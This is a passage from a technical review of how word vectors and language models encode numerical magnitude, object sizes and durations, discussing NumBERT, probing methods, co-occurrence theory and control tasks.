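Zhang and colleagues suspected that encoders learn the sizes of things partly from the numbers written near them. If so, BERT's trouble with numerals would also limit what it learns about objects. To test this, they trained a new version of BERT, called NumBERT, on the same kind of text but with every number in scientific notation. The number 314.1, which is 3.141 × 10², became 3141 followed by an exponent marker and a 2. This makes the order of magnitude a separate item in the text, so the model doesn't have to work it out from a string of digits.

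NumBERT did about as well as BERT on standard language tests. After training NumBERT, the researchers froze its vectors and probed them in the same way as the others. Its accuracy was 40 percent for length and 32 percent for both mass and price, slightly lower than BERT's.

Accuracy is a blunt measure here, because it penalises a prediction that is one order of magnitude off as much as one that is four off. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used earth mover's distance. This measure treats each distribution as a row of piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance moved. For buckets in a row, it comes to

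$$D(p, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{11} \left| P_k - Q_k \right|$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of the two distributions that lie in the first $k$ buckets.

Suppose all the real masses for "dog" are in bucket 4. A prediction that puts everything in bucket 5, from 32 to 320 kilograms, has a distance of 1. A prediction that puts everything in bucket 8, from 32 to 320 tonnes, has a distance of 4. Both score zero on accuracy. The published distances for the classifier are on a smaller scale, and lower is better:

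| Quantity | Baseline | word2vec | ELMo | BERT | NumBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Mass | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.057 |
| Price | 0.057 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.051 |

word2vec does not beat the baseline on any of the three quantities, and NumBERT comes first or ties for first on all of them. Zhang and colleagues consider this the most robust of their measures, though they warn that the choice of measure changes the ranking.

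The published figures probably don't follow the definition, however. For the regression probe, the distance is the same for all four encoders (0.072 for length, 0.077 for mass and 0.087 for price), which would be a strange coincidence given that their accuracy on length ranges from 12 to 24 percent.

A likely explanation is that the software treated the twelve probabilities as twelve ordinary values and compared the two lists after sorting them. Sorting discards the information about which bucket each probability belongs to. The regression always puts a probability of 1 in one bucket and 0 in the other eleven, so its sorted list never changes. If the largest true probability is $m$, the top entries of the two lists differ by $1 - m$, and the other eleven differ by $1 - m$ in total. The average difference is

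$$\frac{(1 - m) + (1 - m)}{12} = \frac{1 - m}{6}$$

The average of $m$ is the "ceiling" in the accuracy table. With ceilings of 0.570 for length, 0.537 for mass and 0.476 for price, the formula gives 0.072, 0.077 and 0.087, which match the published values to the last digit. This calculation is based on the published tables, and Zhang and colleagues don't discuss it.

If the explanation is right, both predictions for "dog" would have a distance of zero. The published distances would then only compare how concentrated the predicted and real distributions are. Neither NumBERT's lead nor word2vec's failure to beat the baseline would show how close their predictions are to the right order of magnitude.

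### Trying the probes on other data

Two further tests don't depend on this measure. In the first, Zhang and colleagues applied the probes trained on DoQ, without further training, to the cleaned version of Verb Physics, the set of comparisons between objects. People wrote the labels for these comparisons, so a probe gains nothing here by reproducing DoQ's errors. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the test set of about 1,500 comparisons:

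| Source of the prediction | Regression | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 74 | 38 |
| ELMo | 72 | 47 |
| BERT | 71 | 49 |
| NumBERT | 76 | 54 |

Always giving the most common answer would score 57 percent, so this time the regression works and the classifier fails. The classifier probably fails because it compares only the most probable bucket for each object. Two objects often share a bucket, and the classifier then labels them equal even if one is several times as heavy as the other.

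NumBERT scored 76 percent, close to the 77 percent that DoQ's own medians achieve and about the most one could expect from a probe trained on DoQ. The model that Yang, Birnbaum and colleagues trained on such comparisons had scored 87 percent.

The second test used the prices of 1,888 products from Amazon, with narrower buckets that each span a factor of four. The regression was right 27 percent of the time with NumBERT, 25 percent with BERT and 23 percent with word2vec, compared with 18, 14 and 9 percent for the classifier. The regression's poor results on DoQ therefore don't show that a single predicted value is a bad way to read sizes from vectors.

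NumBERT scored best on both tests with both kinds of probe. The margins are small, but NumBERT and BERT have the same size and architecture and trained on the same text, so the number notation is the most likely cause.

The evidence that contextual encoders in general represent sizes better is weaker. Zhang and colleagues conclude from word2vec's low accuracy on DoQ that learning from context improves the representation of sizes. Yet with regression on Verb Physics, word2vec beat BERT by three points and ELMo by two. With the classifier, the order was reversed, but all three scored below a baseline that always gives the same answer.

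The encoders differed in training data and input as well as in their use of context. word2vec was trained on Wikipedia, BERT on Wikipedia and books, and ELMo on about 800 million words of news. ELMo and BERT received a sentence with a helpful adjective, while word2vec received only the name.

Word2vec also handles names made of several words poorly, because averaging their word vectors gives "dog house" and "house dog" the same vector. DoQ contains many phrases, while Verb Physics consists mostly of common single nouns, which could explain why word2vec trails on DoQ but not on Verb Physics. If so, the contextual encoders do better because they combine words better, rather than because they encode more information about the size of a dog or a house.

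### How long things last

DoQ also contains durations, but Zhang and colleagues didn't probe them. Reporting bias affects durations too. People rarely write that it took three seconds to open a door, but they might if it took an hour.

In *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision*, Zhou, Ning and colleagues (2020) tried to get around this with indirect evidence. They searched Gigaword, a large collection of news articles, for phrases about time. Given "Jack rested for 2 hours before the speech", their software removes "for 2 hours" and labels the rest "hours". The nine labels range from seconds to centuries. Other patterns give upper limits on duration. If someone opened a door during a fire alarm, opening it took no longer than the alarm.

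The search found 25 million examples, which also covered how often events happen and at what time of day or year. Zhou and colleagues trained BERT further on 4.3 million of them and called the result TacoLM. Because this training changed BERT's parameters, TacoLM's scores show what BERT can learn from extra examples about time but can't show what its original vectors contained.

The error in a predicted duration is the number of units between it and the right answer, so "minutes" instead of "days" is an error of 2. On sentences from a second news collection, TacoLM's average error was 0.75 units, compared with 1.33 for ordinary BERT. BERT made its predictions by filling the gap in phrases like "I ran for 1 ___". On a dataset where people had estimated the durations, TacoLM's average error was 1.49 and BERT's was 1.77.

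TacoLM's error was 44 percent lower than BERT's on the news sentences but only 16 percent lower on the human estimates. The news sentences favour TacoLM because they were collected with the same search patterns as its training examples. The human estimates are therefore the fairer test, though they cover only 142 events.

Zhou and colleagues also trained both models to decide whether events in news articles last more or less than a day. TacoLM got 81.7 percent right and BERT 73.7. The gap was much smaller on the duration questions in McTACO, a test of common sense about time. Each question has several candidate answers, and Zhou and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model judged all of them correctly. TacoLM scored 34.6 percent and BERT 33.4, a difference of about four questions.

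Zhou and colleagues looked at BERT's original vectors only once in the study, in a two-dimensional plot of verbs for events that last seconds, weeks or centuries. The three groups overlapped a good deal in ordinary BERT and were easier to separate in TacoLM. The overlap is weak evidence that BERT's vectors lack information about duration, because a linear probe, which the study didn't train, might still find a direction for duration among all 768 coordinates.

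Yang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Event Duration Prediction via Time-aware Pre-training*, also trained BERT further, using articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They hid each duration, such as "23 years", and had BERT predict it from the rest of the sentence. One version predicted the unit, and the other predicted the logarithm of the duration in seconds. Only the second can distinguish 1 minute from 40 minutes, because the first labels both as "minutes".

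The extra articles helped only a little in predicting whether an event lasts more or less than a day. The version that predicts seconds scored 86.4 percent with them and 84.8 percent without them. On a separate set of Wall Street Journal articles, adding them lowered its score from 81.9 to 80.5 percent. In these tests the researchers added "lasting ___" after each event, which may have helped BERT use information about durations it had already learned. The researchers suspect the extra articles helped so little because many of the events are abstract, and writers rarely mention how long such events last.

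On McTACO, the extra articles raised the same version's score from 25.5 to 39.7 percent. It scored 40.0 percent without any training on McTACO questions. This is good evidence that ordinary news text contains usable information about durations, but the predictions were far from exact. The researchers accepted any answer within 3 units of the prediction on the logarithmic scale, a tolerance they had tuned on other questions. If they used natural logarithms, that is a factor of about 20 in either direction, so for a prediction of one hour they would accept anything from 3 minutes to 20 hours. The version that chooses a unit has no adjustable tolerance and scored 25.5 percent.

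A larger encoder can do as well without the extra articles. Virgo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *AcTED*, compared these models with RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor to BERT:

| Model | McTACO duration questions fully correct (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT | 32.3 |
| TacoLM | 34.6 |
| BERT with news articles, predicting seconds | 39.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 40.5 |
| RoBERTa-large with AcTED's examples | 49.2 |

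AcTED's examples cover only 1,000 events. For each one, a first model estimates the duration in 50 sentences from Wikipedia, and the most common estimate becomes the event's duration. The estimates often have two peaks. For example, playing music takes minutes or hours on one occasion, but a person may also play music for years. Human raters accepted 93 percent of the shorter durations but only 77 percent of the longer ones. Virgo and colleagues used only the shorter peak, partly for that reason and partly because writers are more likely to state the longer durations explicitly.

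Language models can now collect such facts from text. *TComQA* (2025) describes a system that uses these models to find typical durations and other facts about time, with over 80 percent precision as judged by crowd workers.

### Estimates from recent language models

In most recent tests, researchers ask a model for an estimate instead of probing its vectors. The model can therefore reach a good answer by reasoning as well as from information stored in a word's vector, so the scores can't be compared directly with probe scores.

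The estimates are informative but not precise. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked models for 178 averages that are unlikely to appear in any text, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models had to give a probability distribution for each average, and the researchers compared its centre with an estimate from a few randomly chosen records.

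OpenAI's o4-mini came closer than estimates from five records for 74 percent of the health statistics, 51 percent of the company finances and 37 percent of the salaries. Against estimates from thirty records, it came closer for 38, 51 and 9 percent. Its estimates were still useful when combined with real data. Across all the models, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models do better at this kind of task, but extra reasoning doesn't always help.

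Overconfidence also appears when only the order of magnitude matters, as it did with the twelve buckets. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. They requested ranges that should contain the answer 99 percent of the time, but the ranges contained it about 65 percent of the time. Asking for more certainty hardly widened the ranges. The main models were small, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so larger models may do better.

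For weights, the most detailed recent results come from models that receive pictures. *PhysQuantAgent* (Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues, 2026) used videos of about 300 household objects with known masses, half of them under 80 grams. Each estimate was scored by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated masses by the larger, so 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.72, the score for an estimate that is 1.4 times too high or too low. It reached 0.75 when the image also showed the object's height and width. These estimates are far more precise than a tenfold bucket, but the model had much more information than a name.

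An object's name may add little once a model has a picture of it. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a model estimated the masses of five objects from images alone, with an average error of about 150 grams. Naming the object did not significantly improve the estimates, but the test used only five objects and the errors varied widely, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Models have also improved at estimating how long work takes, and can now rank some tasks by duration nearly as well as people can. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The rank correlation was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude received only a title and a description for each task, while the developers knew the code.

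Claude was worse at estimating the actual lengths. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and on a logarithmic scale its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for the developers. Ten worked examples raised its correlation only to 0.48.

Durations that depend on a person's situation remain difficult for models to infer. In *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer from a tweet and its picture whether the writer would stay in a city for up to a day, up to a month or longer. They report that even the best models they tested struggled. But the right answer is often unclear. Labels from people and language models agreed on only 36 percent of the tweets before the researchers resolved conflicts and discarded unclear cases.

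Models are much worse at estimating how long they themselves take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models to predict their own running time on 68 tasks, such as writing a short program. GPT-5's estimates were typically six times too long. It often predicted a time that would suit a person, but finished in seconds. Text contains plenty of information about how long people take to write a program, but a model's speed depends on the hardware and software that run it, and the prompt doesn't give that speed.

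## How does number information get into word vectors?

Wallace and colleagues found number values in word vectors but did not establish how they get there during training. They suggested tracing the information back to the training text. GloVe learns only from which words occur near each number and how often, so information about a number's size must come from one or both of these.

### The words that follow a number

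Naik and colleagues looked for such traces in a million sentences containing numbers, taken from Wikipedia and the Gigaword news collection. They compared the words directly after the numbers 1 to 10 with the words directly after large numbers, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of all numbers that the word $w$ follows, $p(c)$ is the share that belong to class $c$ (small or large), and $p(w, c)$ is the share for which both are true. If the word and the class are unrelated, the PMI is 0.

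Suppose a sample has a million numbers, half of them small, and "July" follows 10,000 of them, of which 9,000 are small. The PMI of "July" with small numbers is $\ln(0.009 / (0.01 \times 0.5)) = \ln 1.8$, or about 0.59. A rare word that occurs three times, always after a small number, would score higher, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. To keep such words off the list, Naik and colleagues added 100 to every count. In this example, that lowers the rare word's score to 0.01 but the score of "July" only to 0.58.

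These are some of the nouns with the highest scores:

| Numbers | Wikipedia | News |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | %, July, million | percent, p.m., billion |
| Above 1,000 | Summer, Census, Election | World, GMT, Olympics |
| Above 3,000 | BC, RPM, inhabitants | Composite, block |
| Above 10,000 | Exchange, HD, Delhi | ZIP, University |
| Above 100,000 | Elected, Ontario, Owner | Tel, refugees |

Some of these words limit the number before them. A day in July is at most 31, and most percentages are at most 100. Together, such limits could sort numbers into rough size bands. But many of the words indicate the kind of number rather than its size. "Census" and "Olympics" mostly follow years, and a ZIP code isn't a quantity. "Million" is misleading because it follows small numerals that stand for large amounts.

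Naik and colleagues suggest that such differences explain why their vectors separated very small numbers from very large ones in the similarity tests. That is plausible, though they didn't check it by removing the words and retraining. These words alone seem less likely to explain how Wallace and colleagues' probe could estimate numbers below 1,000 from GloVe vectors with a typical error of 14.

If size information comes from context, training on more sentences with numbers might give better vectors. Naik and colleagues trained each method twice, once on 56 million sentences that all contained numbers and once on 56 million chosen without that condition. The table shows the percentage of broad tests passed (those where the rival is the furthest number) and the R² for predicting a number from its nearest neighbours.

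| Method | Broad test, number sentences | Broad test, any sentences | R², number sentences | R², any sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 72.8 | 74.0 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| fastText | 96.7 | 97.9 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| word2vec | 93.6 | 94.2 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

The extra numbers didn't help on the broad test, and the R² scores were mixed. On the two stricter tests, both versions were at or near chance, so those tests could hardly have detected an improvement. The unrestricted sentences also contained many numbers. The experiment therefore suggests that more text of the same kind doesn't help, but it doesn't show that context is unimportant.

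Deng and colleagues reached a similar view of recent text embedding models. They used the length of each number's input vector as a stand-in for its frequency in training, since earlier work had linked the two. The models generally did no better with numbers that were frequent by this measure.

### Frequency as a clue to size

Frequency could also reveal size in a more direct way. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, counted the number words from 1 to 99 in Google's collection of digitised books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly with the square of the number, so a number ten times as large was about a hundred times as rare. Numerals written in digits had nearly the same profile. If $f(n) \approx C/n^2$, then

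$$\log n \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log C - \log f(n)\right)$$

In the English data, the logarithm of a number word's frequency and the logarithm of the number's size share 82 percent of their variance. A vector that recorded only the word's frequency would therefore also record the number's approximate size on a logarithmic scale, and a linear probe given only log frequency could predict log size with an R² of 0.82.

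The rule has exceptions that would cause errors in such a probe. Multiples of 10 and, to a lesser extent, of 5 are unusually common, so the probe would underestimate 50. Pajot and colleagues also found that 24 is more common than 26, and 36 more common than 34, which they attribute to the simpler factors of 24 and 36. Years are a bigger problem, because the vector lengths that Deng and colleagues measured suggest that 1800 and 2000 are more frequent than numbers in the middle of the range.

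Frequency alone can't explain GloVe's results, because a linear probe recovered the numbers from 0 to 999 far more accurately than it could have even from a single direction that encoded their logarithms exactly. Frequency might still explain part of the result, and several studies offer evidence about how much.

Rinaldi and Marelli argue that word frequencies alone can't reproduce the dependence on ratio that they found in word2vec vectors. Anceresi, Zdanowski and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations*, extended that work to digits, using fastText vectors trained on 11 billion words of Italian. For numbers up to 19, the cosine distance between two vectors correlated with the difference between the numbers (0.86 for digits and 0.85 for words). This is good evidence that the order of small numbers can be learned from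 text, but it doesn't separate the effect of context from that of frequency, because frequency also falls steadily over most of that range.

Cacioli tested frequency more directly by comparing numbers in large language models with nouns of matching frequency. The distances between the nouns' vectors correlated with differences in meaning (0.41 to 0.66) but hardly with differences in frequency (0.04 to 0.17). So frequency doesn't produce a size-like order in words generally. The control isn't decisive, though, because nouns differ in many more ways than numbers do, which would make a small effect of frequency harder to see.

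A number's frequency seems to affect its vector. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, a 2026 paper on three language models, measured how much a number's vector varies from one sentence to another. This variation correlated with the logarithm of the number's frequency at 0.83 to 0.85. One explanation is that common numbers occur in more varied contexts. But the larger numbers among the 26 tested also tended to be rarer, so the correlation could partly reflect size.

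A better design compares numbers of almost the same size. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) used it to study how well large language models count the items in a list. Accuracy followed the frequency of the correct answer more closely than its size, so the study then compared unusually frequent numbers with their immediate neighbours. The same comparison would suit a probe, which should give 30, the more frequent number, a lower value than 29 if it relied on frequency.

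### How co-occurrence can produce a scale

A theory published in 2026 explains how vectors could encode position on a scale even if every word were equally common. It comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, and starts from a result about word2vec. With enough coordinates, training gives words $i$ and $j$ vectors whose dot product is approximately their PMI:

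$$w_i \cdot w_j \approx \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding the two words near each other, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. Dividing by the separate probabilities removes the direct effect of frequency. The resulting table shows how much more or less often each pair occurs together than chance would predict.

The theory's main assumption is that the PMI of two words on a common scale depends only on the distance between them. January and February, for example, should have the same PMI as November and December. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the scale by the same amount doesn't change their PMI.

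Waves follow from this assumption by a short calculation. Take the row of the table for the month at position $x$, multiply each entry by the height of a wave, $\cos(ky)$, at that entry's position $y$, and add up the results. The months at distance $d$ on either side have the same PMI with month $x$, and their two wave heights add up to

$$\cos(k(x+d)) + \cos(k(x-d)) = 2\cos(kd)\cos(kx)$$

For each distance, the result is a multiple of $\cos(kx)$, so the whole sum is too. Multiplying the wave by the table therefore only scales it by a constant factor, which makes the wave an eigenvector of the table. The dot products of the word vectors have to reproduce the table, and the vectors' main coordinates are these waves, each scaled by the square root of its factor. If PMI falls off smoothly with distance, the slowest waves get the largest coordinates.

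For months, the slowest waves are a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle a year. Together they put the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. A scale with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve instead. Karkada and colleagues worked out its shape for a PMI that falls exponentially with distance. If the scale runs from −1 to 1, the size of the $n$-th wave is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

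where $k_n$ is the wave's frequency and $\sigma$ measures how slowly the PMI falls. When it falls very slowly, the first wave is $\sin(\pi x/2)$, which rises all the way from one end of the scale to the other. That wave alone explains 98.6 percent of the variance in position, and a linear probe can add faster waves to straighten the curve further. This would explain why a weighted sum of coordinates recovers a position so well, even though training never rewarded the model for storing positions.

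### Months, years and places

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle, except that "May" was misplaced because it is also a verb. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which many articles discuss. A linear probe could read the year from the vectors, and its training error fell at about the predicted rate as it used more waves. For 48 US states, the main coordinates varied slowly across the map, as expected if PMI depends on distance. The same shapes appeared in the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

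The months don't need to occur together for their vectors to form a circle. When the researchers set the PMI between every pair of months to zero, 1,000-coordinate vectors still formed a circle in the right order. The order came from other seasonal words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order.

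The context words that Naik and colleagues found could affect number vectors in the same way. Two numbers might get similar vectors because both often precede "percent", even if they rarely appear in the same sentence. Nouns may also get information about some scales from nearby numbers, as has been suggested for size.

However, Karkada and colleagues didn't test integers as quantities. They mention number lines as an example of a scale with two ends, and they used the words "one" to "seventeen" only as a control, to confirm that the order of the months can't be recovered from words unrelated to the seasons. The years are written as numerals, so the theory helps explain the vector for "1776", but as a date rather than an amount.

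The assumption probably fits integers less well than years. It would require 1 and 2 to have the same PMI as 901 and 902, and round numbers to follow the same pattern as other numbers. If PMI depended on the ratio of two numbers instead, the same mathematics would apply with $\log n$ as the position, and the vectors would have the kind of logarithmic spacing that Cacioli found in language models.

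Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry. They recovered the circle of months from only 17 million words of Wikipedia. In that text, the distance between two months explained 87 percent of the variation in how strongly those months were associated. They also tested musical chords and stars, but not integers.

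### Patterns that repeat every ten numbers

Number vectors also contain much faster waves, which Fu and colleagues detected as peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks appear in raw counts of how often each number occurs, presumably because round numbers are so common.

A peak at 10 doesn't mean that a probe can read a number's last digit. The frequency list separates 70 from 71, but it has little to distinguish numbers ending in 3 from numbers ending in 7. Fu and colleagues measured the difference with a linear probe that predicts the remainder when a number is divided by $T$. They corrected its accuracy for guessing:

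$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

For the last digit, $T$ is 10, so the κ of 85 percent for their 300-million-parameter Transformer means the probe got about 87 percent of last digits right. Both the frequency list and their LSTM stayed at chance, and Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's number vectors capture little beyond frequency. Adding connections that let information skip layers raised the LSTM's κ to 39 percent.

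A construction from their proof shows how separate the last digit is from size. Give each number a single coordinate,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$$

where $n \bmod 10$ is the last digit and $\lfloor n/10 \rfloor$ is the number without it. For 37, these are 7 and 3. The strength of the pattern at interval 10 depends only on $A$. With $A = 1$ and the numbers from 0 to 999, two choices of $B$ give opposite results:

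| $B$ | Coordinate for 37 | R² for size, linear probe | Best accuracy for the last digit, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 7.003 | 0.0004 | 100% |
| 20 | 67 | Above 0.999 | 10.9% at most |

With the small $B$, all numbers ending in 7 lie close together, whatever their size. With the large $B$, the numbers are in order of size, and a linear probe can't pick out the ones ending in 7 because they are scattered along the whole line. Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates and can hold both kinds of information, but evidence that they hold one kind isn't evidence that they hold the other.

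### Removing co-occurrence from the training data

To find out where the last digit comes from, Fu and colleagues retrained the Transformer on about 10 billion tokens of web text after removing different kinds of information.

| Change to the training | κ for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible at once | 77 |
| At most 2 numbers visible at once | 53 |
| Only 1 number visible at once | 45 |
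| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72 |
| Text cut into pieces of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | Chance |

The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, including the final one, so frequency is enough to produce them. However, the probe could recover a number's last digit only when the model had learned from numbers in some kind of context, so that information requires more than frequency.

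Both the surrounding words and the other numbers in a text contribute, and neither gives the full result alone. Replacing a text's numbers with sequences from other documents keeps the usual patterns among numbers but breaks their link with the surrounding words, and κ falls from 85 to 29. Showing the model one number at a time keeps the link with the words but removes the patterns among numbers, and κ falls to 45. This second result is harder to interpret, because the shorter pieces of text probably also make the model worse at language in general.

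Word2vec vectors trained on the same text scored 29, and vectors built directly from a PMI table scored 27. Simple co-occurrence therefore carries some information about the last digit, but the Transformer extracts more, even when it is given only one number at a time. The experiments don't identify which words carry this information.

In its simplest form, the theory of Karkada and colleagues doesn't predict the peaks. If PMI falls exponentially with distance, each faster wave is weaker than the one before, and nothing singles out an interval of 10. A peak there requires round numbers to stand out, or numbers 10 apart to share more contexts than numbers 9 apart.

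Fu and colleagues probed these retrained models for remainders but not for size. The model trained on randomly replaced numbers would be a good test of the frequency account, because its training text kept the original frequencies but not the original contexts. If a probe could still recover size from its vectors, frequency alone would be enough to encode size.

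## What does a successful number probe prove?

If a probe predicts a value close to 71 from the vector for "71", without having trained on that number, this doesn't prove that the model behind the vector has learned how large 71 is and uses that information. The probe itself might have learned the task, it might have inferred the value from the number's spelling, or the model might contain the information without using it.

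### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

A probe trains on labelled examples, so a flexible one might memorise answers instead of finding them in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. In their main example, a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as "adjective". In the matching control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising which word has which one. Selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo, in percent:

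| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is hardly better than the linear probe at real tagging but much better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Wallace and colleagues, who presented their number probes at the same 2019 conference, compared their results with random vectors and untrained networks instead of using control tasks. A control task would have added little, because they tested the probes only on numbers missing from the training data. If every integer from 0 to 999 were given a random value, the values of 70 and 72 would not help predict the value of 71, and even the most flexible probe could do no better than guess the mean. Hewitt and Liang note that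 accuracy on a control task can't rise above chance for words that don't occur in the training data. Memorisation therefore can't explain GloVe's low error on held-out numbers.

A probe's success is weaker evidence when training and test items overlap, as they do in the number-word comparisons of Johnson and colleagues and in most of Verb Physics, or when the probe has many coordinates and few examples. Cacioli fitted a linear probe with 4,096 coordinates to 26 numbers and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer. Random values would have fitted just as well, so Cacioli used other tests to check the probe's direction.

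*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best possible model for one only memorises, which makes the task quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags depends only on the probe. Its own probe got 74 percent of random tags right, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the vectors, and finds that this works without the careful tuning that selectivity requires.

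Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the shortcut is a vector's position in a model's chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels among vectors from the same position. For numbers, the obvious shortcut is length, which Zhu and colleagues controlled for with random numbers of matching length. As expected, their probe for the second number in a question did about as badly as this control at positions before that number appeared.

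### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A probe that doesn't memorise can still get a high score because the input makes the answer easy to work out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two others. The floor is the best score one can get from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score one can get from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the probe recovers this share of it:

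$$U_H = \frac{R^2_H - \rho^2_O}{\rho^2_I - \rho^2_O}$$

Here $R^2_H$ is the probe's score on held-out data, $\rho^2_O$ is the floor and $\rho^2_I$ is the ceiling. $U_H$ is 0 if the probe does no better than the simple inputs and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. When the probe predicts categories, accuracy replaces R².

One of Garg's examples is a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour during play. A linear probe on its internal vectors classified squares as black, white or empty with 74 percent accuracy, when chance was 46 percent. But a predictor that was given who had placed each disc, and ignored later colour changes, was 80 percent accurate. With a ceiling of 100 percent, $U_H$ is −0.30, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks the changes. A linear probe that labelled the discs "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white provided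 better evidence. It was 99 percent accurate and recovered 92 percent of the headroom.

Garg also examined probes that judge whether a statement is true. A classifier that used only short strings of characters and words from the text was right 97 to 99 percent of the time on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe could hardly do better. A more informative test trained the classifier and the probes on these number statements, then tested them on statements about Spanish–English translations. The classifier did no better than chance, while probes on a language model's vectors were right 97 percent of the time.

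### ELMo and GloVe measured against a floor

The results that Wallace and colleagues published allow the same calculation for ELMo and GloVe, though they didn't make it themselves. A numeral fully determines its value, so the ceiling is 100 percent. For ELMo, the simple input is the number's spelling, and the untrained character CNN provides a floor. On picking the largest of five numbers between 0 and 9,999, that network scored 84 percent and ELMo 76:

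$$U_H = \frac{0.76 - 0.84}{1 - 0.84} = -0.5$$

For decoding and addition, where the scores are errors, a ceiling of 1 reduces the formula to

$$U_H = 1 - \left(\frac{\text{RMSE}_H}{\text{RMSE}_O}\right)^2$$

where $\text{RMSE}_H$ is ELMo's error and $\text{RMSE}_O$ is the untrained network's. These are ELMo's values of $U_H$ for all three tasks:

| Task | 0–99 | 0–999 | 0–9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
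| Largest of five | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
| Decoding | 0.21 | −0.94 | −0.96 |
| Addition | 0.56 | −0.15 | 0.56 |

The 0.33 comes from a difference of one percentage point, 98 against 97. On the two larger ranges, ELMo scores well above the floor only in addition up to 9,999, where the scores varied widely. Spelling is therefore still enough to explain its results.

GloVe ignores spelling, so the natural floor is a set of random vectors, which tell the probe only that two numbers are different. Random vectors scored 21 percent on picking the largest of five numbers up to 9,999 and GloVe scored 72, which gives

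$$U_H = \frac{0.72 - 0.21}{1 - 0.21} \approx 0.65$$

ELMo's raw score is four points higher than GloVe's, but GloVe's is much better evidence that a model can learn the sizes of numbers from text, because GloVe's lead over random vectors must come from how people use the numbers. That includes how often they use each number, and Wallace and colleagues didn't test a stricter baseline that gives the probe only each number's frequency.

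The floor for ELMo may be too high, because the untrained CNN is a separate network with left padding, not ELMo with random weights. The ceiling may be too high as well. A vector containing only the number's logarithm scored 68 percent on the same task, so a probe can miss information that is certainly there. GloVe's share could therefore be an underestimate, and ELMo's vectors could contain more than the probe extracted. Garg also recommends choosing the floor before looking at the scores, which isn't possible with results published in 2019.

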